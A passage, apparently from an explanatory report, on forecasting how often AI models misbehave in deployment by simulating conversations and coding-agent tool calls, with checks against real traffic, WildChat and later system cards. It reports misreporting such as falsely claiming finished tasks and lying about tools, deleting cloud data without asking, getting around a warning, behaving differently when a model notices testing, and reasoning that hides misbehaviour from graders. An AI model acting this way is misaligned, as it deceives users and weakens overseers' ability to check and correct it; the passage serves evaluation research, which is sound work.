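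The unfaithful setup caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changed prompts can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the setup accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. Chance can explain little of the error, because 200,000 responses would contain about 70 cases at the observed rate and about three at the forecast rate.

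They suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the test responses and the live service's, which they have since fixed. OpenAI regards this as good news, because a test setup is easier to improve than a forecast of what users will ask. But the breakdown covers a single release, in which one chat model replaced a similar one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. If a new feature leads users to make requests that nobody made before, the old log contains no prefixes for them.

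Prompts also drift without a new release, which may partly explain why the rate in a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between models. The largest changes, however, were between models. The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecasts came from 11 December to 31 January and the outcomes from 12 to 26 March, so the prefixes were by then between six weeks and three and a half months old. Williams and colleagues had chosen long windows to cover seasonal variation, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. A shorter window supplies fewer turns, which makes rates in the rarest categories harder to estimate.

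A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, but this difference seems to be small in simulations that start from real prompts. GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones to be tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each of six groups of conventional tests. The simulations avoid most of the cues, such as exam-style questions, that reveal a conventional test.

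### Simulating tools for coding agents

A faithful test setup is hardest to build for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. The evaluator usually can't restore all of them to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding tool, using only tasks for which they had the full state of the code. The second model could see what had happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and look up past tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to network services.

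To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4-based judge the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that cannot tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time. However, the team tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. The score is also an average over ordinary tasks, while a rare failure may depend on an unusual event, such as a service that stops responding mid-task.

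### Using public conversations instead of private logs

Auditors without access to a company's logs can run the same procedure on a public collection of conversations. The random sample then supports a claim about how the model responds to that collection, but auditors have to assume that the result also holds for the company's traffic.

Williams and colleagues tested this assumption with WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their transcripts published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the rates differed from those in real ChatGPT traffic by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations from recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would have the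 lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a companion study of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real traffic. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to support a claim such as "below 10 per 100,000". The WildChat data could also reveal a fault specific to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in deployment, although the models that wrote WildChat's original replies did not.

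Predictions from WildChat were much worse for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. A few extreme misses or a different way of averaging probably explain this figure, because they also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories. But their likelihood-based score was also significantly worse for these six categories. The obvious reason is that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

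Auditors usually cannot see a model's reasoning either, and some definitions of misbehaviour depend on it. For instance, a response counts as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true after its reasoning indicated it was false. Williams and colleagues regraded the WildChat responses without showing the grader the reasoning. The average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With more models, Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The effect varied by category, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

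Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. This supports using public prompts to rank models, but it does not show that the rates are right for the other companies' products, because Sheahan and Carroll had no real traffic from those companies to compare them with.

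### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 turns, based on GPT-5.4 traffic. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported that the company could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. The new harassment forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000. But OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both with the new method. Most of the more than sixfold gap between the published forecasts therefore seems to come from changes in measurement rather than in the models. To keep a forecast checkable, a developer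 has to preserve the procedure that produced it and apply the same procedure to the new model's traffic.

The GPT-5.6 card predicts changes by comparing two simulations, which avoids much of the fixed bias. To check the setup, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. This check doesn't measure the error that arises when prompts change. The main predicted increase was in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

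One forecast in that card was checked against actual use. The simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast a decrease instead. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks, and the grader flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for behaviour of at least this severity, compared with 73 of Sol's, a 53% reduction. If we treat the two counts as independent, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 30% to 69% for that reduction.

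One reason to be cautious about the forecast for Astra is that the simulation may have been less convincing to Astra than to Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI found a similar reduction, 57%, after removing the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, but this would not remove tasks in which a model was aware of being tested and didn't say so.

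The grader also relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's own tests indicate that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models took severe actions equally often. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests of what the models did, including one where it tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. But checking the forecast against real traffic would not reveal that the grader had become less sensitive, because it would miss the same actions there too.
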